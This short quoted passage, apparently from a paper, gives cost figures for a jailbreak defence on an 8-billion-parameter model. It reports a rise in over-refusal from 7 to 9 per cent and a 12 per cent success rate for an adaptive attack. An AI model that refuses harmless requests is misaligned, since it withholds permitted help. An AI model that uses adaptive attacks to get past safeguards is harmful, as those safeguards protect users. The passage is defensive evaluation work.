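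"The defence uses one 8-billion-parameter model, which reads 500 tokens and writes 306 per harmless response, compared with 500 and 300 without the defence. Set-up took 0.3 hours on one H100, including testing 160 settings. We used 16 prompts for the vector and 200 for the settings. The over-refusal rate was 9 per cent, compared with 7 per cent without the defence. An adaptive attack at 3.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs per request had a 12 per cent success rate."
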